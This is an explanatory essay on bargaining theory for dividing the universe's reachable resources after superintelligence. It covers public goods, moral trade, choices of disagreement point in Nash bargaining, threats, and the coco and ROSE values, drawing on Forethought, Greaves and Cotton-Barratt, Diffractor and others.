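*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is the dollars spent on their own comforts, *y* the dollars spent on their own simulations, and *g* everybody's total spending on consensium.

| Who decides | Comforts | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | The rest | $0 |
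| Everyone, with equal shares but no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone, with equal shares and coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone buys comforts until another dollar adds only 0.025 utility, which happens at $400, and then switches to simulations. If all ten billion people act together and each put a dollar into consensium, it receives $10 billion. That is worth 0.05 utility to each person, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. Acting together raises each person's utility from 260 to 505, even though they value a dollar spent on their own simulations five billion times as much as a dollar spent on consensium.

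In this model, coordination is worthwhile only if the number of people exceeds that ratio, so at least five billion have to take part. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. This is an argument for spreading power widely. The lottery does badly by this standard unless people make a deal before the draw, because it gives everyone an equal chance but leaves a single owner.

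The result depends on people's preferences. Some people may spend a fixed fraction of their money on good causes, however much good each dollar does, as many seem to now. Coordination wouldn't change how much they spend. If people want only a limited amount for themselves, a single ruler may spend more on shared goods than a large population would, because only one person's private wants have to be met first.

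People also need a way to make everyone pay for a shared good. Forethought looked at contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. A contract that requires every signature fails if one person refuses, and one that requires 90% tempts people to leave the signing to others. In a model with 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own, such a contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001% as much, it almost never succeeds, even though each signer would pay $1 and receive $900 in benefits.

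A superintelligence could make contracts easy to make and impossible to break, but it might not solve this problem. Someone who expects a deal could alter their own mind so that they no longer care about the shared good. Nobody could then offer them terms they would accept, and the others would have to provide the good without their help. This also weakens the hope that a superintelligence could run Nash's rule by detecting false reports, because this person's report that they don't care about the good would be true.

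For these reasons, Forethought prefers a government that taxes people and spends the money on shared goods they vote for. That would greatly change any plan that lets owners do as they like with their own galaxies. It also brings back some of the faults of voting, since a minority may have to pay for things it doesn't value while its own causes get nothing.

A stranger possibility is evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may contain a vast number of other decision-makers who reason much like us. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose has a reason to fund what they all value, since the others will probably do the same. On this view, even a lottery winner with total power might fund the shared project. But the winner would have to accept a controversial theory of decision-making, and writers at Forethought disagree about how large the effect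 would be.

### Moral trade

People who share no project can still gain from having different priorities. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria worries about animals and Paul about global poverty. He becomes a vegetarian in exchange for her giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this otherwise, and both think the trade makes the world better.

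Trade can work even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that fights gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so both people prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam.

Tomasik applies the idea to a race for advanced AI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, and each side has a 50% chance of winning. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, each side expects 50 from the race. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species, so the welfarists could remove the suffering creatures the ecologists would miss least. This compromise might give each side about 60 for certain.

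Ord sees trust as the main obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat, and receipts or deposits can help with that. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, which no contract can guarantee. The prospect of trade may even encourage bad behaviour, since someone who doesn't care about animals could start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop.

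*Convergence and Compromise* presents a more hopeful view of trade after superintelligence, when contracts might be unbreakable and negotiation almost effortless. In its example, one group wants a pleasant, fairly ordinary civilisation and another wants as much happiness as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way, and the second could have every other galaxy that civilisation can reach. Both would get nearly everything they want, even if one group were much smaller.

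This works because the first group is easy to satisfy. If both groups wanted unlimited resources for very specific purposes, they would have to find something that serves both purposes, such as a society that is both very happy and very wise. According to the essay, people with linear preferences are unlikely to find one often. Similar views can be especially hard to combine, since two people who both care about worship but serve different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

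Even a perfect combination has limited benefits for a large party. In the 60-30-10 example, it could raise the group of 60 from 0.6 to at most 1, while the group of 10 would gain tenfold. A moral public good can produce much larger gains when millions of people take part, because each person's contribution benefits all of them.

### Does compromise waste most of what the future could be worth?

Some people will object that this settles for far too little. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of possible futures. If that is right, and only the group of 10 has correct values, a split in proportion to numbers achieves a tenth of what was possible. If only one person in a million had correct values, it would achieve a millionth. Someone confident in their own values might prefer a small chance of controlling everything.

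But a small chance has the same problem as a small share, because with linear preferences, a 10% chance of everything is worth exactly as much as a certain tenth. Compromise looks wasteful compared with a world in which the right people are certain to win, but no fair procedure guarantees that they will.

Power matters more here than confidence. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of seizing control of the future, and its leaders have linear preferences that hardly anyone shares. If every person had equal weight, the leaders would get almost nothing they want. By their own standards, they should therefore gamble on seizing control, unless the race would destroy a great deal or others would punish them for racing. The argument for compromise is much stronger for people who want vast resources but have little power, because they would almost certainly lose a race as well as a vote.

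They may also get more than a proportional share. *The value of moral diversity* describes an auction of space in which most people want only the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, so distant ones stay cheap. Two small groups buy the distant galaxies, *B* people with the right values and *R* rivals who want them for something else. The fraction of possible value achieved is *B*/(*R* + *B*). If one person in a thousand had the right values and nine in a thousand were rivals, the result would be 10%, although the other 99% of people wanted only nearby space.

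The number of rivals could be much larger, however, because wealth and long reflection might lead many more people to want unlimited resources. *Convergence and Compromise* guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would make up only 1% of the people competing for distant galaxies, and they may not agree with one another.

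MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he now guesses 5–10%, largely because of the prospects for trade. That guess leaves out the risk of vast suffering, which threats could make worse. He therefore agrees with the objector that most of the value will probably be lost, but he doesn't conclude that one person should rule, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right values.

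Being unsure which values are right doesn't settle the choice between the proposals either. Someone who thinks each of the three groups is equally likely to be right, and has linear preferences, expects a third of the possible value however the stock is divided among them, even if one group gets all of it. John recommends broad representation partly as a hedge against moral error, but a hedge raises the expected value only if some of the views can be satisfied with a small share of the stock or have diminishing returns.

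A shared project could reduce the waste much more. If the group of 10 is right and the project really is worth 0.8 per unit, funding it achieves 80% of the possible value instead of 10%. What people happen to agree on then matters more than how selfish they are. Forethought gives examples of agreements that would be a mistake by its own standards, such as leaving large parts of space as empty nature reserves or punishing wrongdoers far too harshly. In those cases, it would have been better if people had spent the resources on themselves because they failed to coordinate.

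## How the disagreement point is chosen

Nash's rule compares the parties' gains over the disagreement point, so moving that point can change the result even if nobody's preferences change.

Suppose two parties split one unit of resources and each party's utility equals its share. If they would get *d*₁ and *d*₂ without a deal, their gains from any full split add up to 1 − *d*₁ − *d*₂. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. The first party's share is

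*d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

If both would get nothing without a deal, each receives 0.5. If they would instead get 0.6 and 0.1, the surplus is 0.3, and they end up with 0.75 and 0.25.

A commenter under John's post on Deep Democracy gives an example in which the disagreement point reverses the choice between two options. One party cares about suffering everywhere, and the other cares only about its own surroundings.

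| Gains measured from | Option A | Option B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present course of events | 2 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 20 | 24 |
| The worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 | 10,004 and 8 | 120,024 | 80,032 |

Option B wins in the first row and option A in the second. The worst possible outcome is 10,000 units below the present course for the first party but only 2 units below it for the second. Measured from that outcome, switching from A to B raises the first party's gain by 0.02% and cuts the second's by a third. The first party therefore gets the option it likes less because its worst outcome is so much worse. Allowing lotteries doesn't remove the effect. In the first row, the best lottery gives B a 75% chance, while in the second row no lottery beats choosing A for certain.

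### Everyone dead

One candidate for the disagreement point is that everyone dies, perhaps because rival projects race to build a superintelligence and lose control of it. Money and armies would not improve anyone's position in that outcome, but choosing it favours people who want far more than survival, because Nash's rule gives people with modest wants only a tiny part of the resources.

It also gives a veto to anyone who would prefer an empty universe. Antinatalists think that creating new people is wrong, and some of them may consider any populated future worse than extinction. Any agreement that includes such a future would then leave them below the disagreement point. The designers could leave these people out, but then the bargain would no longer include everybody.

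Extinction is also a poor forecast of what would happen if talks failed. A race could end in extinction, but somebody might win it.

### Present holdings continued

Another possible disagreement point is that life goes on roughly as it does now and people keep what they own. This favours people who are already content. When the commenter who gave the reversal example tried out Nash bargaining, they found that anyone happy with the default had disproportionate bargaining power.

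Present wealth hardly matters for people with linear preferences, because everything anyone owns today is tiny beside 10^18 stars, but it matters a great deal for people with modest wants. Suppose two people, like the group of 60 in the earlier example, mostly want comfortable lives, which take 1% of the stock each. One is already comfortable without any of the stock, and the other is destitute. Nash's rule gives the destitute person 1% and the comfortable person 99%. The destitute person gains so much from the first 1% that more would raise that gain by only a small proportion, whereas the comfortable person's gain keeps growing with every extra star.

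Whether present holdings deserve that much moral weight is a separate question. They are also a doubtful forecast of what will happen without an agreement, because companies and governments will presumably go on building AI, so holdings may soon change.

### The expected result of a race

A more realistic disagreement point is what each party expects from competing. Suppose the first party has a 60% chance of building a superintelligence that serves it alone, the second has a 10% chance, and there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. With linear preferences, the disagreement point is (0.6, 0.1), and Nash's rule gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The leader gets less if the race is more dangerous. If the chance of disaster were 65% and the chances of winning were 30% and 5%, the parties would get 0.625 and 0.375.

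Esteban and Sákovics (2008) argue in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* that strength affects more than the starting point. In their example, two siblings inherit ten euros. A legal dispute would waste seven, leaving two for the stronger sibling and one for the weaker. Nash's rule splits the seven euros they save by agreeing equally between them, so the stronger sibling gets 5.5 and the weaker gets 4.5.

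But the siblings could first agree to take the amounts they are sure of, two euros and one euro, and then argue about the other seven. A dispute over those seven would again leave them with two and one, so the final deal must give them at least four and two. They can repeat this until nothing is left. The stronger sibling ends up with 20/3 euros and the weaker with 10/3, the same ratio as in court. With the same reasoning, the leader in the race with odds of 60% and 10% gets about 86% instead of 75%.

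Esteban and Sákovics present this as a theory of what people will agree to, and they reserve moral judgement for the conditions that made one side stronger. Their argument also works only if the parties can limit their conflict to part of the prize. Siblings can sue over seven euros instead of ten, but two countries may have no way to race for only 30% of the future, because the winner could take back what the loser had already been promised.

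Nobody knows each side's odds of winning a race, either. If each side believes it has a 60% chance, no split can give both what they expect. One side could try to prove its lead by showing its research, but the other might copy that research. The parties' own actions can also change the disagreement point. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes an approach in which each party picks a fallback strategy and the two strategies set the disagreement point, which lets parties use their fallback strategies as threats.

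### Each party's worst outcome

Some candidates for the disagreement point require no forecast. One assigns each party the utility of its worst available option. This point may be impossible to reach, since the parties may not all have the same worst option.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, examine this point for a different kind of bargain. They imagine someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct and lets the theories bargain over what to do. Each theory has a weight *p*ᵢ, which is how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The person then chooses the option with the largest value of

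(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

In one example, Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four applications. He is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans do.

| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
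| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are no better than the cash grants by either standard and much worse by the first, so they shouldn't affect the choice among the other three. But if Abdullah gives the two theories equal weight, adding the rat proposal switches his choice from the disease programme to the cash grants. Without it, the worst values are 10 and 0. The disease programme has gains of 5 and 9 over these, and its product of 45 is the highest available. With the rat proposal, the worst values are −50 and 0. The cash grants then have gains of 60 and 10, for a product of 600, while the disease programme has gains of 65 and 9, for a product of 585.

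Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a narrower definition avoids this, by taking each theory's worst value only from the efficient options. Abdullah would then ignore the rat proposal, and the disagreement point would stay at (10, 0).

This repair is only partial when the bargainers are people. If someone's favourite outcome is torturing everybody else, that outcome is efficient because any change would make the torturer worse off, so it would still set the disagreement point for all the victims.

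### What carries over from moral theories to people

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider using a random dictatorship among the theories, or some outside point such as doing nothing, as the disagreement point. They find none of the choices uniquely compelling. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if negotiations failed. The person can only look for a disagreement point that leads to sensible advice.

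People can negotiate and leave, so there is a fact about what would happen if their negotiations failed, even if nobody can predict it well. This is the main difference from bargaining among theories, and it gives realistic disagreement points an advantage that they lack there.

Several lessons still carry over, including that options nobody would choose shouldn't affect the result, and that a bad enough disagreement point for one side can outweigh its huge advantage in numbers. Suppose 99 people want one plan and one person wants another. Each person gets a utility of 1 from their own plan and 0 from the other. If the disagreement point is 0 for the one person and −100 for each of the 99, Nash's rule selects the one person's plan. Each of the 99 already gains 100 under that plan by avoiding disagreement, and getting their own plan would raise that gain by only 1%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt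 derive the general condition for this and call the theory's position in such a case very weak.

They also give an example that supports John's advice to hold a single bargain over everything. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. The donation matters more under a utilitarian theory, and the killing matters more under common-sense morality. If she holds a separate bargain on each question, with equal weights and worst-case disagreement points, she tosses a coin for each, and the average value under each theory is 0. If she holds a single bargain over both, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which has a value of 9 out of a possible 10 under each theory.

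Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a rival method, which puts the theories on a common scale and adds up their values. One reason is that Nash's rule can rate splitting a charity budget and tossing a coin for all of it as equally good, while most people who want to split a budget wouldn't accept the coin toss. The same objection applies to people dividing the reachable resources only if their utilities are linear.

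### An equal split

The disagreement point could instead be an equal share of the resources for everyone. This doesn't reward strength or present wealth, and it guarantees that nobody does worse by bargaining than by taking their share and leaving.

Using equal shares as the disagreement point favours people who can do well on their own. When the shared project of the 100 people was worth 0.5 per unit, Nash's rule gave the three groups 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, with gains measured from nothing. The group of 60 could get 0.6 from separate shares, so it gained nothing by cooperating. If gains are measured from equal shares instead, about 67% is spent on the project and the utilities are about 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, so the largest group gains from cooperating and the smaller groups get less than before.

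There may also be little left to bargain over if each party can fall back on its own share. The commenter under the Deep Democracy post had tried to divide a charitable budget among different worldviews, with a default in which each spent its own share. Usually each worldview had some option that suited it so well that no compromise could improve on the default for all of them. When the default was a neutral zero instead, the bargainers did reach compromises, but many would have preferred their own share. That seems to favour the equal split, since a rule that makes people compromise when they prefer their own shares to every available deal is hard to justify as a bargain.

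### The lottery as a fallback

A random dictatorship could also serve as the disagreement point. For people who dislike risk, it is a worse fallback than an equal split, so they have more to gain from a deal. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, a 2023 post by the AI researcher davidad, proposes that all stakeholders submit their own models and goals, and that the designers look for the Nash bargain with a random dictatorship as the disagreement point.

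Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply a similar idea to moral theories. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it seems, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has reason to make concessions to a small minority. This differs from an ordinary random dictatorship because a delegate may have agreed to vote for a compromise.

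Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates matter too, 10% that all animals do, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. She imagines 100 delegates, divided among these views in proportion to her confidence. The 40 who care only about human welfare prefer pork pie, but the other 60 strongly object to it. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, which nobody strongly opposes.

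Delegates in this scheme bargain in the belief that a lottery will pick the winner, but the option with the most votes actually wins, so an option that almost everyone hates can't win by luck. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would see through the deception. A thought experiment can assume that delegates don't know this, but human bargainers would soon work out that a small minority had no real chance of winning, and would stop making concessions to it.

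A real lottery has a more serious problem, which Thomas Cederborg identified in the parliamentary version of extrapolated volition. Arbital now carries a 2023 note by Yudkowsky that accepts the criticism. Suppose 1% of people are trolls who sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the lottery is worth

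0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to everyone else. This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would rather let the trolls have all the resources, on condition that they did no harm. Yudkowsky concludes that the trolls could take the entire future, and agrees that this is reason enough not to use the lottery as a fallback.

That is the most the trolls could demand, and Nash's rule would stop well short of it. Suppose a troll values having the whole stock for harmless purposes as highly as creating hell. If trolls are a fraction *p* of the population, everyone else agrees about what heaven is, and hell is *H* times as bad as heaven is good, then Nash's rule gives the trolls

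*p* + *p*²*H*

of the stock. With Yudkowsky's numbers, this is 2%, twice their proportional share. Hell would have to be 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good before they got everything.

One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* thinks the problem is unlikely to matter, partly because true fanatics are rare. The formula partly supports this, because the trolls' extra share depends on the square of their numbers. If only one person in a million were a troll, hell would have to be about a trillion times as bad as heaven is good for the trolls to get everything. But a superintelligence might be able to make it that bad. In the thought experiment in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the machine creates 10^15 new minds for each victim, designed so that the victim cares about them as much as possible, and then tortures them. The victims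 accept this punishment to avoid a worse one.

The commenter also suggests that designed minds might be capable of as much happiness as suffering, which would keep *H* small. They also doubt that anyone would still want eternal torture after enough reflection. The reply is that, whatever group takes part, the procedure gives the most extra influence to whoever most wants to hurt others, so removing religious fanatics would just pass the advantage to the next most cruel people.

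In the discussion of davidad's list, one commenter explains that the lottery would be conditional, like Salamanca's, so the winner could not make anyone worse off than they would be without a superintelligence. That would prevent a winner from condemning others to hell. But a critic answers that this condition would let two people veto every improvement. If both are cruel enough to insist that no heretic's life may get better, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, then no change that helps anybody is acceptable to both.

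### Relative utilitarianism

Another response keeps the disagreement point but replaces the product with a sum. Relative utilitarianism sets each party's utility at 0 for the disagreement point and at 1 for the party's best outcome among those that leave nobody below the disagreement point. It then picks the option with the largest total. Because each party's utility is scaled to its own range of outcomes, the original unit doesn't affect the result.

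Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends relative utilitarianism with an argument about coin tosses. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of two people. Under Nash's rule, the arbitrator tosses a coin. But by the usual axioms of rational choice, a coin toss is worth the average of its two results, so nobody should strictly prefer the toss to both results. Peitler therefore requires that an option chosen when lotteries are unavailable remain a best choice when lotteries are allowed. Only relative utilitarianism meets this requirement along with efficiency, equal treatment and a few other conditions.

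The disagreement point still matters a lot. Ana and Ben's three policies give them (9, 1), (4, 4) and (6, 3). Without a deal, Ben gets nothing, and what Ana gets varies.

| Ana's fallback | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.42 | B |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.32 | C |
| 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.20 | A |

As Ana's fallback improves, the choice moves from Ben's favourite to hers. A better fallback shortens the range between her 0 and her 1, so each unit she gains counts for more.

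The rule can also reproduce the result of a majority vote. Suppose groups of 60, 30 and 10 people divide one stock, with linear preferences, and nobody gets anything without a deal. If the groups' shares are *x*, *y* and *z*, the total is 60*x* + 30*y* + 10*z*, which is largest when the group of 60 takes everything. Peitler accepts that giving one person a whole dollar may not look fair, but argues that fairness can mean equal consideration instead of equal results. The rule allows either of two similar people to get the dollar, so a coin toss can decide between them. That defence works for two people and a dollar, but in the larger case there is no tie to break, and the other 40 people have no chance of getting anything.

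Peitler also designs a procedure for an arbitrator who doesn't know the parties' utilities, though the parties must know each other's. Each party proposes an outcome and states how good it is for each party on the scale from 0 to 1. If there are two different proposals, any party can reject the one with the higher total and take a gamble instead. A party with a stated utility of 0.8 would have an 80% chance of choosing any outcome it liked and a 20% chance of causing the disagreement outcome. It will reject the proposal if its true utility is below 0.8, so inflated claims tend to fail. But the arbitrator must be willing to carry out the disagreement outcome, and nobody should run this procedure if that outcome is extinction.

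### Fairness and the reason to join

Nash's rule never gives a party less than its disagreement payoff. This gives the party a reason to join if that payoff is what it would really get without an agreement. If the disagreement point is fictional, even a fair one, the party is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well by joining as by refusing.

Suppose the parties would get 0.6 and 0.1 from a race, but an ethicist thinks the leader doesn't deserve its advantage and measures gains from (0, 0). The rule then gives each party 0.5, so the leader does better by refusing and continuing to race. Measuring gains from an equal split or a lottery has the same effect. In the discussion of Deep Democracy, one participant who cares more about Nash's way of weighing preferences than about the rest of the theory conceded that without a real disagreement point, it won't be rational for everyone to take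 part.

This matters most for parties with armies or advanced AI projects. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* argues that any serious proposal has to be more attractive to powerful states than acting without a deal. Some states might prefer to destroy a minority that strongly disagrees with them and then negotiate with whoever is left. The commenter adds that relative power changes over time, so a state may delay an agreement or sign one it intends to break.

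A designer who already controls the system and can't be stopped doesn't need the parties' consent, so it can use whatever disagreement point seems fairest. Anyone else has to concede something to stronger parties. One way to keep these concessions small is to measure gains from a fair point but rule out any deal that gives a party less than it would actually get without one. In the race, this gives the leader 0.6, the same as it would get by refusing, and the weaker party 0.4, which includes the whole surplus. In practice, the leader would need slightly more than 0.6 to have a reason to sign.

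The conflict is also milder before anyone knows who will lead. If each party is equally likely to get the 60% chance or the 10% chance, both expect 0.35 from a race. Nash's rule then gives each 0.5, so the realistic point and the fair one lead to the same split. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses deals that are possible only before an intelligence explosion, or early in one, because they depend on nobody knowing the outcome. Such a deal would still have to hold after one side pulled ahead, when the leader would expect 0.6 from breaking it and only 0.5 from keeping it.

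## Threats and preferences about other people's lives

Because the disagreement point affects the deal, parties have a reason to make the failure of talks as frightening as they can. A threat is a commitment to harm another party if talks fail, made to gain better terms. Under Nash's rule, a threat can succeed without anyone carrying it out.

### Nash's threat game

In 1953, Nash extended the theory of bargaining to cover threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail. The two commitments set the disagreement point, and the parties then apply Nash's rule to that point. Both know the rule in advance, so each picks the commitment that will get it the best deal, even if carrying it out would be foolish.

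Suppose two parties split one unit of resources, and each party's utility equals its share. If neither can hurt the other, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each gets 0.5. Now suppose the first party can lower the second's utility by 0.5 by giving up 0.1 of its own, and commits to doing so if talks fail. The disagreement point becomes (−0.1, −0.5). Compared with that outcome, a deal raises their combined utility by 1.6. Each party gains half of that, so the first ends up with 0.7 and the second with 0.3. The first party doesn't have to carry out its threat or lose the 0.1, because the second accepts this split.

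In this example, the first party's share is (1 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, so it depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. A threat to lower the victim's disagreement payoff by *h* and the threatener's by *c* raises the threatener's share by (*h* − *c*)/2. The threatener gains whenever *h* is greater than *c*, and gets everything if *h* exceeds *c* by 1. If both parties can make the same threat, each gets 0.5 again, but a breakdown in bargaining would leave each at −0.6 instead of 0.

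The victim of a threat can even end up worse off than if the parties had never negotiated. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example in which both parties get 3 if each does what is best for itself. Bargaining from there would give each of them 4. The second party also has an action that would reduce its own payoff by 1 and the first party's by 6. If it threatens to take that action, the disagreement point moves to (−3, 2), and the deal gives the first party 2.5 and the second 4.75.

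All this assumes that the parties would carry out their threats. Once talks have failed, hurting the other side only wastes 0.1. Treutlein points out that people often can't commit to such actions, and thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion anyway. Superintelligence could weaken the first objection, because a technology that made contracts unbreakable would probably make threats believable too.

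### The coco value

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) study what happens when the parties can also pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors, here called Vera and Walt, each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vera makes $3 per customer and Walt makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

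| Profits (Vera, Walt) | Walt at the airport | Walt at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vera at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| Vera at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

The coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive") splits this game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the vendors maximise their total profit, which is $680, and share it equally, so each gets $340. In the competitive part, each tries to maximise their own profit minus the other's. Both would go to the beach, where Vera would be $200 ahead. Half of this gap, $100, moves from Walt to Vera, which leaves her with $440 and him with $240. To carry this out, she takes the beach alone, makes $600, and pays him $160.

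The calculation assumes transferable utility, meaning the parties can pay each other in something like money, which each of them values in exact proportion to the amount. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that it also requires binding agreements and people who are indifferent to risk. They show that the solutions Nash, Raiffa and Selten developed for such games all give the same result under these assumptions. The assumptions are reasonable for a day's hot-dog sales. For the reachable resources, they would require everyone to have linear preferences however large the amounts, and someone who mainly wants a house and a garden doesn't have such preferences.

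Kalai and Kalai prove that only the coco value meets five conditions, one of which is that a party never loses by gaining an extra option. They defend this condition by saying an arbiter shouldn't punish people for revealing what they could do. But the same condition rewards people for finding new ways to do harm.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, LessWrong writer Diffractor gives the example of a torture curse. Suppose you don't care whether you use it, but your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid it. Under the coco value, learning the curse earns you $500. Everyone therefore has a reason to invent worse and worse weapons, even though nobody plans to use them.

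### Fallbacks that each party would really choose

Diffractor concludes that the condition about extra options must be dropped. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If your car has no steering wheel, through no fault of yours, a sensible opponent will swerve. If you do have a steering wheel, your opponent can demand that you sometimes swerve too, so the extra option makes you worse off. Similarly, you might pay someone whose only alternative to a deal was to hurt you, through no choice of their own, but that is no reason to pay someone who could do something else.

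Diffractor's first fix requires each party's fallback to be its best response to the other's. Giving up 0.1 to hurt someone after talks have failed is never a best response, so the disagreement point in the earlier example returns to (0, 0) and each party gets 0.5. The parties may also coordinate their fallbacks through a shared random signal, as drivers do with traffic lights, provided no party would gain by ignoring it.

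Diffractor names two big problems with this. First, there are usually many such fallbacks, some better for one party and some for the other, and no obvious way to choose among them. Second, with more than two parties, it is unclear what a group could get by itself, because that depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights. A commenter adds that parties would have a reason to change their own preferences before the talks. Someone who learned to enjoy hurting the other side would really choose to do it, so hurting them would count as a legitimate fallback.

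Treutlein shows how a third party can disrupt a bargain. If two parties pursue separate projects, they get 5 each, and a third party who benefits from both projects gets 15. If the two work on a joint project instead, they get 8 each and the third party gets 5. No feasible deal gives the pair 8 each and the third party 15. Treutlein suggests measuring each party's gains against the best it could do if the others made whatever efficient deals they preferred. This baseline excludes actions taken purely out of spite, but it allows parties to stop doing things that benefit others.

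### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. It also starts from transferable utility, and for two parties it averages the results of two imagined negotiations.

1. Vera moves first and takes the beach. If she did nothing else, Walt would follow her there and make $100. She pays him $20 to go to the airport instead, where he makes $80, so he still gets $100 and she keeps $580.
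2. Walt moves first and takes the beach. Vera would follow him and make $300, so he pays her $60 to take the airport, where she makes $240. This leaves him with $140. But they would make more in total if they swapped places, so she guarantees him his $140 in return for the beach and keeps the other $540.

The average is $560 for Vera and $120 for Walt. This split is less equal than the coco value's, so resisting threats is a different aim from sharing equally. The ROSE value's advantage appears when Walt acquires a weapon.

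| What Walt can do | Coco value (Vera, Walt) | ROSE value (Vera, Walt) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |
| Cost Vera $200, wherever she goes | $340, $340 | $560, $120 |
| Cost Vera $200 only if she goes to the beach | $360, $320 | $530, $150 |

In the second row, the weapon lowers Vera's profit by the same amount whatever she does, so it gives her no reason to change her plans and Walt can't extract anything with it. In the third row, the weapon works as a trap. If Walt moves first, Vera now prefers the airport without being paid, so he keeps $200 instead of $140. Making the trap deadlier wouldn't earn him any more.

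Diffractor accepts that such conditional threats still work, though only in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them. If both sides had perfect traps, the result would be close to a coin toss between the two sides' favourite outcomes.

The coin toss also sets a minimum when the parties have no money to trade with. Any deal that fits the ROSE approach must be at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin for control, with the winner limited only by the loser's freedom to walk away. Nash's rule doesn't guarantee this minimum. In the example with one unit to split, the toss gives each party 0.5 on average, so ROSE rules out a split of 0.7 and 0.3.

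However, this protection depends on what the winner can take. Suppose the parties own other things too, and the winner can demand them up to the point where the loser would rather walk away. The threat then affects the outcome again, because it lowers what the loser would get by walking away. With the threat in place, the second party would accept anything down to −0.5 and the first anything down to −0.1. The winner gets 1.5 if it is the first party and 1.1 if it is the second, so the first party averages 0.7 and the second 0.3.

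An older suggestion from LessWrong also uses a lottery. Each person has an AI delegate, and the delegates negotiate before a draw that will put one of them in control. To block threats, the designers make every delegate treat any outcome worse than the lottery as exactly as bad as the lottery. Threatening a delegate with even a hellish outcome then has no effect. But the delegate also has no reason to prefer the lottery to that outcome, so it protects its person poorly if somebody carries out the threat.

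Diffractor leaves other problems unsolved besides conditional threats. There can be more than one ROSE deal, and the parties may disagree about which to choose. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over that choice, with less at stake each time, but a commenter points out that one stubborn party could still threaten to wreck everything. Diffractor also hasn't proved that a ROSE deal always exists when people can't pay each other. In a later comment, Diffractor reports a rule for two parties that avoids the problem of conditional threats, but hasn't yet extended it to more than two.

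It is also hard to say which commitments should count as threats. One commenter imagines someone who could break into your home and steal your gold. Your promise to defend it makes stealing less attractive, just as Walt's trap makes the beach less attractive, but few people would want a rule that ignored your promise. To distinguish the promise from the trap, the parties need to agree on who is entitled to what, but in a dispute over the reachable resources they are still trying to settle that.

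### Refusing some of the time

A party can also discourage unfair demands without any special rule. Yudkowsky suggests accepting them only some of the time. If you think half is fair and the other side insists on 60%, you accept with probability just below 5/6. The other side then expects slightly less than half, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, and would have done better by asking for half. You still expect about a third, more than you would get by always refusing.

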